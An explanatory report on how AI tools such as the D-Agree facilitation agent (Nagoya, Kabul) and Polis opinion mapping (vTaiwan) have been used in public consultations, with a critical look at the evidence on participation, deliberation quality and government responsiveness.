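# AI in large public consultations: what deployments show about participation and the quality of deliberation

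## What AI does in a public consultation and how to judge the result

In a public consultation, a public body asks people for their views before it decides. The subject may be the design rules for one neighbourhood or a national pension system, and anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of people may answer. Some consultations only collect opinions, while others aim for deliberation, a discussion in which people give reasons, hear other views and may change their minds. Governments and civic groups now use AI in both kinds. Software screens comments, prompts people who have gone quiet, sorts replies into themes and drafts the summary that officials read. Much of the newer software relies on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, classify and write prose.

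The first argument for using AI in a large consultation is the amount of human work it would otherwise require. A facilitator, who keeps a group on its subject and sees that everyone gets a say, can serve roughly 6 to 12 people at a time, according to the studies reviewed in the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.) Five thousand people in groups of eight would need 625 facilitators at once. Written comments also take a long time to read. France's Grand Débat, a 2019 national consultation, drew 1.9 million submissions through its online platform. At one minute each, one person would need about 31,700 hours to read them, or some 18 years of full-time work.

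Participants on a crowded platform cannot keep up with the contributions either. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how people post their own ideas without noticing anyone else's, duplicates accumulate, and the consulting authority struggles to evaluate the answers.

### Three formats

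In the oldest format, people send comments to officials. When Cambridge, England, consulted on a design code for its northern neighbourhoods in 2024, residents filled in an online survey and pinned suggestions to a map. Any number of people can take part in this format, but they talk to the authority and hardly to each other.

In a second format, people vote on statements, which are short opinions or proposals written by the organisers or other participants. In 2024 more than 18,000 people took part in "What do you think, Finland?", run by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. They could agree, disagree or stay neutral on each statement. Sitra used Polis, software that places people who vote alike into opinion groups and draws a map of them. Participants don't have to write anything or give reasons for their votes.

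Live discussion in small groups requires the most effort from people. The participants are often a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen, usually by lot, to resemble the whole population. In Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers of a 2024 assembly on youth homelessness wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30 delegates, who met over two weekends and produced 23 recommendations.

Organisers also combine the formats. Austria's climate assembly of 2022 put its draft recommendations on Polis, where about 6,000 other people could react to them.

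### The jobs AI does

The OECD's 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, which includes the chapter on opportunities, sorts the tools into nine applications by the task each performs. The counts below come from a 2026 policy brief with the same title, in which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung presents the same typology.

| Application | What the software does | Cases out of 50 | Example |
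|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking | Turns many contributions into topics, themes and a summary | 15 | Analysis of residents' comments in Cambridge |
| Virtual assistance | Answers questions about how to take part | 9 | Bogotá's chatbot Chatico, on WhatsApp |
| Translation | Lets people read and write in their own language | 8 | Conference on the Future of Europe, in 24 languages |
| Facilitation | Helps to run live discussions and find common ground | 4 | Voice Matters, a community dialogue in Derry/Londonderry |
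| Moderation | Catches spam, abuse and faked contributions | 3 | TrollWall, on the Slovak president's social media accounts |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text and text into speech | 3 | About 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles in Lugano |
| Simulation | Pictures the effects of a proposal | 3 | Plans for three summer streets in Helsinki |
| Participation architecture | Builds the discussion space around constructive exchange | 3 | Polis in Finland |
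| Information development | Drafts and adapts explanatory material | 2 | Easy Read versions of council documents in Swindon |

The OECD's analysts gathered these 50 uses from 22 countries through desk research, and they warn that the findings are "not generalisable to the broader universe" of AI in citizen participation. Desk research is limited to cases that somebody has written up, and people write up successes more readily than abandoned pilots. The difference between fifteen cases of sensemaking and four of facilitation may reflect where governments put their effort, or equally what was easy to find. The OECD also reports that most adoption is ad hoc or at the pilot stage, with local governments in the lead.

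Four jobs most directly affect whose views are heard: moderation, facilitation, sensemaking and visualisation. Visualisation means drawing maps and charts that show where opinion lies. The OECD does not list it separately because it is part of both sensemaking and participation architecture. Moderation and facilitation are harder to separate. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, note that computer scientists mostly use "moderation" for flagging or deleting posts, while social scientists use "facilitation" for a wider range of active interventions, such as summarising the main points or balancing who speaks. Managing turns is given both labels. The OECD lists Stanford University's discussion platform, which shares out speaking time, under facilitation, while the Stanford team calls its software an automated moderator.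 In the broad sense, moderation covers both screening contributions and managing turns so that discussion stays civil, relevant and open to all. A facilitation agent is software that takes part in a discussion or steers it, for example by asking questions or proposing common ground.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin sees a deeper problem than the shortage of staff, which he calls the trilemma of democratic reform. A consultation might aim for mass participation (most of the population takes part), political equality (everyone's views count the same) and deliberation. Fishkin argues that familiar institutions can achieve any two of these only at the expense of the third. A random sample that meets for a weekend combines equality with deliberation but leaves out almost everybody. An open invitation to deliberate attracts people with the time and interest, so the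 participants don't resemble the population. A mass vote can include everybody on equal terms, but people have little reason to study the question when each vote is one among millions.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving random samples real power, since people outside the sample would have to defer to conclusions they may reject. Fishkin answers that the sample shows what the public would think if it could consider the matter properly. In a 2011 Japanese exercise he cites, support for a pension system of individual private funds fell from 69% to 29% after participants weighed the risk. He concedes that relying on a sample is second best. He would prefer a national holiday on which people are paid to deliberate in hundreds of thousands of small groups, and automated moderation is one way to make that affordable.

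In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) similarly argue that prompting reflection, synthesising opinions and moderating all become cheap per additional participant, because each one adds computing time instead of staff time. That is plausible, but it addresses the cost of running discussions and leaves open who joins them. Behrendt and colleagues argue that language software can't fix low turnout, since organisers have to win people over before the process starts. A thousand automated discussion groups filled by open invitation would still be self-selected, made up of whoever chose to come.

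### Five yardsticks

What counts as improvement depends on which promised benefit is being tested. Participation, deliberation quality, responsiveness, fairness and accountability each need their own evidence, because some can improve while others get worse in the same consultation.

Participation means how many people took part and who they were. The number of sign-ups doesn't show who took part, because 20,000 accounts could belong to people of similar age and income. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, asks for both demographic and attitudinal representativeness, the latter meaning that participants' initial opinions match the public's. A group can match the population demographically and still consist of people who already cared about the issue. Good evidence therefore compares participants with population data and an opinion poll, and reports how many dropped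 out. Crediting AI with wider participation also requires a comparable consultation without AI.

The quality of deliberation depends on whether people gave reasons, listened and answered one another. The number of messages doesn't measure this, because quarrels also produce many messages. Satisfaction scores can mislead too because, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, users may prefer being validated to being challenged.

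Responsiveness is the extent to which officials act on what participants said, or explain why they did not. The evidence for it is a decision that can be traced to contributions, or a published reason for rejecting them. People often measure hours saved instead. Cambridge's consultation team estimated that its AI tool cut the time needed to analyse written contributions by about half, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the council listened. Better evidence is that the city drafted five design principles from the first round of input and asked residents to comment on them. The OECD reports broad agreement in the literature that AI cannot repair the disconnection between consultations and policy decisions.

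Public expectations are low. In the 2023 wave of the OECD's Trust Survey, a large survey of attitudes to public institutions, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt views expressed in a public consultation. On a related question, 39% of people surveyed in 2025 thought it likely that a policy would change if a majority opposed it, and 41% thought it unlikely, according to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026). In the 17 countries with data for every wave, the share who thought change likely had risen by 3 percentage points since 2023.

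The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that 68% believe voting influences what government does, while only 31% believe that people like them have a say in its decisions. Trust in government is 47 percentage points higher among those who feel they have a say than among those who do not. Part of this gap, which is often taken as a reason to consult more, may exist because people who already trust the government are more likely to feel heard.

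A fair process doesn't serve some people or opinions worse than others. Average accuracy can hide unfairness, since a tool that labels 95% of comments correctly could be wrong about every comment in a language that 5% of people used. It is better to break errors down by group, or to check whether minority opinions reach the final summary, where Enríquez and colleagues warn that LLMs often under-represent them. In live discussion, a simple check is to measure how much each person speaks. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) studied 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The chair spoke 60.5% of the words in one meeting, while in another, on disposable shopping bags, 24 people spoke and none accounted for more than 15.8% of the words.

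Accountability requires that outsiders can check what the software did and that a named person or office answers for it. This means publishing the instructions given to the software, the corrections staff made and, where privacy allows, the original contributions. People also need a way to contest the outcome, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung insists on however much of the process is automated. Saying that a human reviewed the output is weak evidence unless the review left a record. Publishing the code is not enough either, because a system whose workings are public could still manipulate people. In the OECD's survey, more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer trust governments to put proper safeguards in place.

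### Measuring the quality of deliberation

Deliberation quality is the hardest of the five to define precisely. The best-known instrument for measuring it is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) derived it in *Measuring Political Deliberation* from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue about shared norms. A coder divides a transcript into speeches, keeps the parts that contain a demand (a proposal about what should or should not be done) and scores them in seven categories.

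Participation is scored 0 if an interruption prevents a speaker from taking part normally, and 1 otherwise. Level of justification ranges from 0, for a demand with no reason, to 3, for at least two complete justifications. Content of justification separates appeals to a group's interest from neutral statements and appeals to the common good. Three categories cover respect for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands, and for counterarguments. Ignoring a counterargument scores 0, and openly valuing it scores 3. The last category, constructive politics, separates speakers who hold to their positions from those who offer a compromise.

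Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. One MP asked the government to keep supporting a fair-play programme, gave no reason, and scored 0 for justification. Another argued for taxing men and women separately because it would give abused women the courage to leave home, and scored 2 for making one complete link between a proposal and its benefit.

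The two coders, both among the index's creators, agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. This slightly overstates the method's reliability, because some categories left nothing to disagree about. No speaker complained of an interruption, and every speech mentioned a group's interests. On level of justification, which requires judgment, the coders agreed 73.2% of the time.

Agreement between coders shows that an index is reliable, but Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, acknowledge that a reliable index may not be valid, meaning that it may not capture what philosophers mean by deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell add that research has set no threshold for high or low quality, so the index can be used to rank discussions but not to establish that any of them was good. It also gives no credit for clarifying questions, such as when a resident asks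 what a plan would cost.

Hand coding is slow, so researchers increasingly use LLMs instead. This revives an old problem with the index, which has no standard rule for combining its categories. Shizgal and colleagues convert every category to a scale from 1 to 4, average each category across a transcript's segments, and then average the categories. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, add up the category scores for each message and average the totals across a group. Both call the result discourse quality, but the two numbers cannot be compared.

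Agreement among several models does not show that they are right, as Shizgal and colleagues accept. They check their scores against a second measure of quality, which an LLM also produces and human annotators validate. Korre and colleagues find that LLMs match people at labelling argument structure and coherence, but struggle with irony and humour and do worse when judging a whole discussion.

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows why one measure is rarely enough. They put 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three to discuss a contested policy by text. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without arguing for a side. Others wrote about the same questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

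Discussions held after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those in the control group, a small to moderate effect. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group. The gain came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same LLM ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, so the reliability of these scores depends heavily on the researchers' checks against a second model and against human readings of 108 messages.

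The results for surveys and opinion change were different. Before the discussion, chatbot users reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than the control group did, but afterwards the difference was no longer statistically significant. People who did the writing exercise rated their own grasp of the policy lower than the video watchers rated theirs. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of overconfidence, although the same ratings on a feedback form would have suggested that the exercise had failed.

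Opinions moved by about the same amount in every condition. On a seven-point scale, the average shift was 0.73 points in the chatbot groups and 0.79 among people who watched the video. If the researchers had followed only the chatbot groups, they might well have credited the AI with the shift.

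## Nagoya and Kabul: an automated facilitator in online discussion threads

In 2013 researchers in Nagoya, Japan, designed an online forum called COLLAGREE, which the city used to collect residents' opinions on its long-term plan. Participants earned points for contributing, and human facilitators kept the discussion moving. The facilitators struggled as the discussion grew. *An Agent that Facilitates Crowd Discussion* (Ito, Hadfi and Suzuki, 2021) reports that some threads held more than a thousand posts. *Reason against the machine?* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2022), a review of online deliberation, cites an estimate that a forum needs one human moderator for every 20 users.

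The team launched a successor in 2018 called D-Agree, a similar forum with a built-in facilitation agent. Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito (2024) explain in *Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving* that the designers hoped to save labour and avoid the biases of human facilitators. The agent predates LLM facilitators, which compose their own messages. It sorts posts with a trained classifier and replies with sentences that people wrote in advance.

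### How the agent picks a prompt

D-Agree relies on a scheme from 1970 called the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS, which treats a discussion as a tree. An issue, which is a question or problem, is at the top. Ideas for solving it branch off below, each with arguments for and against.

Suppose a city asks residents about its riverside. One resident writes that the path is too dark to use after six. The software calculates a probability for each of the four labels and chooses the most probable, which is "issue". A second resident suggests solar lamps, and the software labels this an "idea" and links it to the issue. A third points out that children could then walk home safely from football practice, and the software records this as an argument for the lamps.

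The tree now has an issue, an idea and an argument in favour, but no argument against. In Nagoya the software checked the board every minute and waited for three posts before joining in, so at this point it could pick a template question about the idea's drawbacks. If somebody replies that the lamps would keep people in the nearby flats awake, the software files that as an argument against the idea and restarts its count of posts.

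The team assembled about 200 rules of this kind after consulting professional facilitators. Some detect gaps in the tree, while simpler ones pair the latest post's type with a randomly chosen sentence. A post such as "My grandfather used to fish there" fits none of the four labels, so the agent gives a generic reply. Posts that the agent confidently mislabels are harder to handle. For example, a sarcastic "Lovely, another thing for us to pay for" could easily pass for support.

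An agent limited to fixed templates can't invent facts or insult anyone, and an outsider could read every sentence it might post. The templates are not automatically neutral, though. One reads, "You are absolutely right. Anyone else support {user}'s idea?", with the participant's name filled in. A city employee who posted that under a contested proposal would be taking sides.

The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the language. Ito and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.80 for recognising issues. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed labels and wrongly added ones.) About 88% of the links between posts were correct. The English version that the team later took to Afghanistan did much worse at linking. *A Study on Conversational AI Platform for Participatory Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Haqbeen, 2022), reports a precision of 0.49 for links from ideas to issues, 0.24 for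 links from supporting arguments to ideas and 0.21 for links from opposing arguments to ideas, so roughly four out of five objections that the software attached to an idea were misplaced. The team had trained this version on discussions among translators, English teachers and students living in Japan.

### Nagoya, 2018

Nagoya tried D-Agree from 1 November to 7 December 2018, while preparing a plan meant to guide the city's administration for decades. Residents discussed five themes for 30 days. City staff then condensed the discussion into concrete ideas, and residents had a week to vote on them. The site had 798 visitors, of whom 157 registered.

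Ito and colleagues count 432 submitted opinions, but facilitators wrote 144 of these. The remaining 288 come to fewer than two per registered participant.

| Theme | Facilitator | Facilitators' posts | Participants' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and diversity | Human, using own methods | 43 | 38 |
| Childcare | Human, using IBIS | 21 | 35 |
| Disaster prevention | Agent | 24 | 64 |
| City environment | Agent | 18 | 52 |
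| Attractiveness to industry and the world | Human and agent | 38 | 99 |

The researchers conclude that the agent encouraged people to post more. The three themes with the agent did attract more posts, but each theme had only one kind of facilitation, so the effect of the facilitator can't be separated from the effect of the theme. In a country with frequent earthquakes, disaster prevention might well draw more comments than human rights, regardless of the facilitator.

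They also conclude that humans and the agent work best together. The theme that both facilitated had the most posts and the highest satisfaction, though all five themes scored between 3.2 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. It also had more facilitator posts than either theme the agent handled alone. Participants wrote 2.6 posts there for every facilitator post, about the same as the 2.7 and 2.9 on the agent's themes.

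There is little evidence that the platform widened participation. Ito and colleagues write that it attracted younger people than Nagoya's daytime town meetings, where most attendees are older. But the registration form collected gender and home area, not age, and they publish no age figures. The city also held more than ten town meetings, typically with over 100 people at each, so the meetings probably reached far more residents than the forum.

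The same researchers ran a smaller, better-controlled trial with graduate students from 22 Japanese universities, split at random into two groups of 10 or 11. The students sat in one room, were not allowed to speak, and typed under nicknames. Both groups discussed the same six themes for 45 or 60 minutes each. On each theme, one group had a human facilitator and the other had the agent. The students knew that there was a facilitator but not which kind.

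The agent's faster and more frequent posts made almost no difference to how much the students wrote. They averaged 123 posts per discussion with the agent and 119 with a human facilitator. The agent posted 33 times per discussion and typically responded within a minute, while the human facilitators posted 23.5 times and took more than six minutes to respond.

The students may have replied differently to the human facilitators and the agent. Their replies to the humans' requests contained 8 ideas and 14 arguments for or against, while their replies to the agent's requests contained 22 ideas and only 3 arguments. These numbers are small, and the mix of post types across whole discussions did not differ significantly. The students also rated the human facilitators as more necessary (4.22 out of 5, against 3.61 for the agent) and found it easier to post when a human was facilitating. Every discussion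 had a facilitator of some kind, so the trial can't show whether either kind was better than none.

### Kabul's neighbourhoods

In Kabul, the researchers moved discussion online because large gatherings were dangerous and because residents usually discuss common problems at meetings in mosques, which exclude women and religious minorities. The city is divided into 911 Gozars, traditional neighbourhood units, each with a representative called a wakil who reports the meetings' conclusions to the municipality. The Nagoya Institute of Technology approached Kabul's mayor in early 2019, and the municipality agreed to use D-Agree when it needed to consult residents. Within 18 months the platform had more than 12,000 members, 83% of them men, and had hosted 119 large discussions.

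In one of the first studies, Haqbeen compared a month of discussion without the automated facilitator to a month with it. In early 2020, 1,076 people were invited to discuss, in both months, how Kabul should pursue the United Nations' development goals. Participants mostly raised problems and objections in the first month, and offered more ideas and supporting arguments in the second. But by then they had already spent a month on the city's problems, and might have turned to solutions without the facilitator.

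The municipality then held its consultation on the Gozars from 12 to 28 May 2020. Haqbeen, Sahab and colleagues (2021), in *Using Decision Support System to Enable Crowd Identify Neighborhood Issues*, report that 733 people joined, 124 of them women, and wrote 874 posts across 22 district discussion rooms. The agent worked throughout alongside human facilitators from the district offices and outside urban experts. Participants replied to about 64% of the prompts from either source. The team had set the agent to a "consensus" policy that seeks solutions and positive opinions. In line with that policy, its prompts drew 75 ideas and 28 objections, while the human prompts drew 27 ideas and 36 objections.

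Women made up 17% of participants, which is far from half but better than in meetings they can't attend at all. The improvement could equally have come from an ordinary online forum, because the study design doesn't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of being able to take part from home.

Anyone could join, so the participants were self-selected, but the barriers to taking part were high. The municipality advertised on its website and Facebook page, while the latest figures available to the researchers put internet access at 13.5% of Afghans and literacy at 43% of adults. Many Afghans had cheap data plans that covered only Facebook and didn't work with D-Agree. The software could also process only English and Japanese, so the analysis excluded posts in Dari and Pashto, the country's two official languages.

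A later study compared discussions with and without the agent after the Taliban had returned to power. From 12 January to 11 February 2022, Sahab and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 749 people in Kabul, Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif, Kandahar and Jalalabad. They avoided collecting personal details at such a sensitive time, so they estimated from nicknames that 614 participants were men and 116 were women. People in each city discussed its opportunities and challenges for 15 days without the agent and then 15 days with it.

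Across the five cities, posts per person rose significantly in the second period, as did ideas and arguments on both sides, but the number of issues did not. Posts per person also rose significantly in Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif and Jalalabad individually. The researchers report no significant increase for Kabul or Kandahar.

As in the earlier comparison, assignment was not random and the period with the agent always came second. D-Agree also gave points for posting, replying and liking, and the three highest scorers over the whole month were to receive a certificate. Competition for the certificate could have increased activity in the final fortnight with or without the agent. Three participants in Kabul wrote 105, 122 and 171 posts, compared with a city average of 2.9. Sahab and colleagues found that excluding these three did not change their conclusions.

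### Women's contributions

The best-designed study in the series is a randomised experiment by Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues, *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (*Scientific Reports*, 2023). They assigned 240 Afghans to groups of four, made up of women only, men only or both, some with the agent and some without. Participants discussed the fall of Kabul to the Taliban in August 2021 for two hours, under labels such as "Ms. A" and "Mr. B" that showed their gender.

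Women in women-only groups produced significantly more ideas and used a more varied vocabulary when the agent was present. Because the agent was assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence of an effect than the month-to-month comparisons.

The results are weaker in mixed groups of men and women, which are usual in public consultations. In these groups, the researchers set the agent to respond more favourably to women's posts, to see whether encouragement could offset any inhibition they felt around men. The women interacted more with other participants, but Hadfi and colleagues report no significant gain in the women's ideas or arguments compared with mixed groups that had no agent.

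Some of their other comparisons change two things at once. For example, women raised more issues in women-only groups with the agent than in mixed groups without it, but this could be due to the agent, the absence of men or both.

Favouring one group's posts is reasonable in an experiment that tests for inhibition, but it would be much harder to defend in an official consultation, particularly if participants didn't know about it. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the agent was software.

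The participants were not representative of Afghanistan, although random assignment made the groups comparable with one another. About 10,000 people answered the recruitment call, and 5,898 met the criteria for age, education, English and computer skills. The researchers then chose 240 based on a knowledge test, their English and their use of social networks. All were aged 20 to 30 with at least a college education, in a country where, by the researchers' figures, 23% of women could read. Each participant received $12.50. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would affect a woman who had never used a forum, or who shared a phone with her husband.

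### From more posts to better deliberation

Ito and colleagues accept that the number of posts can't establish the quality of a discussion, so they also count ideas and arguments, which is more informative. A good facilitator asks about the drawbacks of a popular proposal, and a thread with arguments on both sides is more useful to officials than a list of complaints.

The system's labels are still a poor guide to whether participants gave reasons. Haqbeen and colleagues use the post "That's a good idea" as an example of an argument in favour. The post only expresses agreement, and a coder using the Discourse Quality Index would find no justification in it. Judged by its labels, a thread full of such posts would appear to contain many arguments.

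The Afghan results are also partly circular, because the agent asks for ideas and arguments and the researchers measure success by counting them. A higher count shows that people answer the questions they get, but not that they listened to one another. The software that chose the prompts also labelled the replies, so if it misclassified polite agreement as argument, the agent would look more effective than it was. In the student trials in Japan, by contrast, six researchers labelled the posts.

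In the Gozar consultation, 733 people wrote 874 posts, so most must have posted only once. They may have read other people's posts carefully, but the record looks more like a set of separate suggestions than a discussion in which people answer objections and reconsider. Shortall and colleagues found the same imbalance between scale and quality in research on mass online deliberation, which concentrates on technical fixes for handling large numbers of participants and may neglect what good deliberation requires.

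### What officials did with the discussions

In Nagoya, city staff turned the discussions into proposals for a vote. Ito and colleagues write that the city later used the results in its decisions and policies, but they don't identify a specific decision or trace one to a post.

In Kabul, Haqbeen and colleagues compared what residents wrote about 18 neighbourhood functions with the answers wakils had given to a 2013 questionnaire. The wakils viewed 16 of the functions more favourably than residents did. They report that they shared this finding with the municipality, which decided that residents would elect their wakils in future. The city had previously appointed wakils without consulting the public.

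If the consultation caused that decision, it's a striking case of responsiveness. But the researchers write in one passage that the gap between residents and wakils "perhaps" influenced officials, and in another that the decision was a result of it. The comparison was also rough, since the wakils came from only four districts and had answered seven years earlier. The idea of neighbourhood elections also existed outside D-Agree. Kabul Municipality's separate Kabul Solidarity Program planned to train wakils to manage elections for Gozar assemblies. The researchers' account, published in May 2021, describes a decision to hold elections but no actual election, and the Taliban took the city three months later.

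### The team's work since 2024

Members of the team have since used LLMs outside city planning. In *Assessing the Impact of AI Conversational Agents on the Mental Health*, Wang, Sahab and colleagues (2024) had 60 Afghan women talk for an hour with one of three agents. One was a standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The other two had additional instructions or were designed to show more empathy. The researchers measured well-being and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability to cope).

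The team has also studied whether an AI facilitator can ease hostility between ethnic groups. *Unveiling the Power of AI* describes a randomised trial with 128 Hazara, Pashtun and Tajik participants, in online groups of two Pashtuns and two members of the other communities. The trial measured prejudice and anxiety about contact with other groups, which are closer than post counts to what deliberation is supposed to change. Neither study was part of a public consultation.

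## Taiwan and Japan: maps that group citizens' opinions

The D-Agree team tried to improve the discussion thread, whereas Polis, the voting software that Sitra used in Finland, doesn't let participants reply to each other. They write statements of up to 140 characters, and others vote agree, disagree or pass. Audrey Tang, a programmer who was Taiwan's digital minister at the time, argued in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that trolls lose much of their motivation when they can't reply to anyone. Without replies, participants also can't ask each other for reasons, so any deliberation in the strict sense has to take place elsewhere.

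### From votes to a map

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the software's developers, describes the method. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agree that bus fares are too high, 20 disagree and 20 pass, everyone who never saw the statement gets the average, +0.4. The software drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, a threshold the developers call "somewhat arbitrary".

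With 100 statements, each person has 100 coordinates, which is too many to draw. A standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which participants differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. These two directions become the axes of the map. If people who want cheaper fares also tend to want bus lanes and parking charges, one axis can represent all three. The axes have no names, so somebody has to read the statements to work out what each axis means.

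Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who voted on few statements towards the middle of the map. To compensate, the software divides the total number of statements by the number each person voted on, then multiplies that person's distance from the centre by the square root of the result. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction.

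The software then looks for opinion groups with a method called k-means. It places a fixed number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated result. The display changes only after a new number has given the best result four times in a row. None of these steps uses the text of the statements, so Polis worked in Mandarin without adjustment.

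### Group-aware consensus

If Polis ranked statements by overall agreement, the largest group would largely determine the order. Its detailed report can instead rank them by group-aware consensus, which Small and colleagues define as a product over the groups:

**group-aware consensus = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)**

The added one and two set a group's share at one half if nobody in it has voted yet. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. Suppose there are two groups, of 80 and 20 people, and everybody votes on both of these statements:

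| Statement | Agrees in group of 80 | Agrees in group of 20 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78 | 4 | 82% | 79/82 × 5/22 = 0.22 |
| Y | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |

X has more supporters, but Y ranks well above it because a statement needs more than a majority's support to reach the top, and most people in both groups accept Y.

The formula achieves this by ignoring the size of the groups, which can produce odd results. A statement that half of each group supports would score 0.25 and rank above X, which has 82% support overall. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, because each group multiplies the score by a number below one. A statement with 80% support in every group scores roughly 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five. The ranking therefore depends on how the software divides people into groups.

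### Which statements people see

The software picks each participant's next statement at random, with better odds for statements that are new, attract agreement or help to tell participants apart. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, calculated the odds from the source code. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposed, if both are equally good at separating people. Participants may therefore stop seeing an unpopular idea early on. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same odds.

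Gelauff also analysed the votes from 119 Polis conversations, most of them with at least 100 participants. The organisers had typically written 23 statements before anyone else voted. Organisers can also reject statements that participants submit, and the software doesn't notify those participants. In a first session, the typical participant voted on 93% of the available statements when the list was short, and on 15% in more open conversations, where the list kept growing.

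### The Uber consultation of 2015

Taiwan gave Polis its first large test in national policy. In 2014 students and activists in the Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to protest a trade agreement with China. That December the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon held by g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, and asked for a platform where the entire nation could discuss policy, according to Participedia. Volunteers built vTaiwan, a process that combined online voting in Polis with face-to-face meetings between officials, experts and the people affected.

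Its most famous case concerned UberX, the ride-hailing service that taxi drivers saw as illegal competition. The organisers asked whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxi companies. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements over the month from mid-July 2015.

The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers through stakeholder groups and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a mix of regions and genders. Small and colleagues compare the turnout favourably with an opinion poll's. The numbers are similar, but these participants were self-selected, whereas a pollster tries to draw a representative sample. Only about 100 people wrote statements, and moderators removed around half of these as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The final analysis covers the 1,238 people who cast at least seven votes.

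A data scientist at Polis later recalculated the groups for each day, which let Moats and Tseng see how the map changed. It had four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Small and colleagues describe the final two as supporters and opponents of Uber. The supporters praised its service, while the opponents worried about safety, weak regulation and unfair competition.

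Nearly everyone nevertheless approved of seven statements, which included calls for a fair regulatory regime, the registration of private passenger vehicles and permission for drivers to work with several fleets and platforms. According to MIT Technology Review, the two camps arrived at these points by competing for supporters. Each began writing statements about matters everybody cared about, such as passenger safety and liability insurance, and refined them to win more votes.

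Some points on which the camps later agreed closely resemble statements entered by a moderator, according to the list of statements that Moats and Tseng publish. On 30 June, two weeks before the official voting began, the moderator entered a statement that Uber drivers should have insurance. Another of the moderator's statements was that taxi and Uber drivers should be able to work for different companies. Officials learned from the vote that both sides accepted these ideas, which is useful to a regulator, but participants didn't have to come up with them.

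Moats and Tseng also found that the conversation became more polarised for a time. After the map had settled on two groups, people began to argue about whether Uber was a good company, and waves of praise were followed by criticism. Some of these statements were evidently answers to earlier ones, despite the ban on replies. The map split slightly before this change, so seeing the two groups may have encouraged people to take sides. The split could equally have reflected a division already forming in the votes.

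Tang took the seven points into meetings with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules. Shareable reports that taxis no longer had to be yellow and that "high-end" taxi services could operate through apps if they didn't undercut existing fares. The similarity between the rules and what participants supported is better evidence of responsiveness than most consultations can offer, but it doesn't show what the ministry would have done after ordinary talks with the industry. The new rules also didn't end the dispute. Shareable describes continued tension with Uber and rising fines for its drivers.

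### How many laws did vTaiwan change?

vTaiwan's reputation rests heavily on two numbers, 26 and 200,000. In August 2018 its website stated that the process had dealt with 26 cases and that 80% of them had led to "decisive government action", as MIT Technology Review reported. That would be about 21 cases. Government action can mean many things short of a new law.

Other accounts give vTaiwan more credit. Noveck writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that people helped to craft "26 pieces of national legislation". Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* reports 28 issues, 80% of which led to legislative action.

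Tang gave a more modest account in a January 2020 interview, published as a transcript by SayIt (2020). Noveck and a colleague asked whether the figure of 26 pieces of legislation was still right. Tang replied that "a few" had moved from draft to passing parliament, but that the total had not changed. The 26 therefore included drafts, and it is unclear from the reply how many had become law altogether.

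Online alcohol sales illustrate the difference. In spring 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss how to allow such sales without making it easy for children to buy alcohol. They recommended that customers pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores. The government put these suggestions into a bill within weeks. Then a new administration took office, withdrew all pending bills and never revived this one. If the website counted the bill as decisive action, its 80% figure includes a proposal that never became law.

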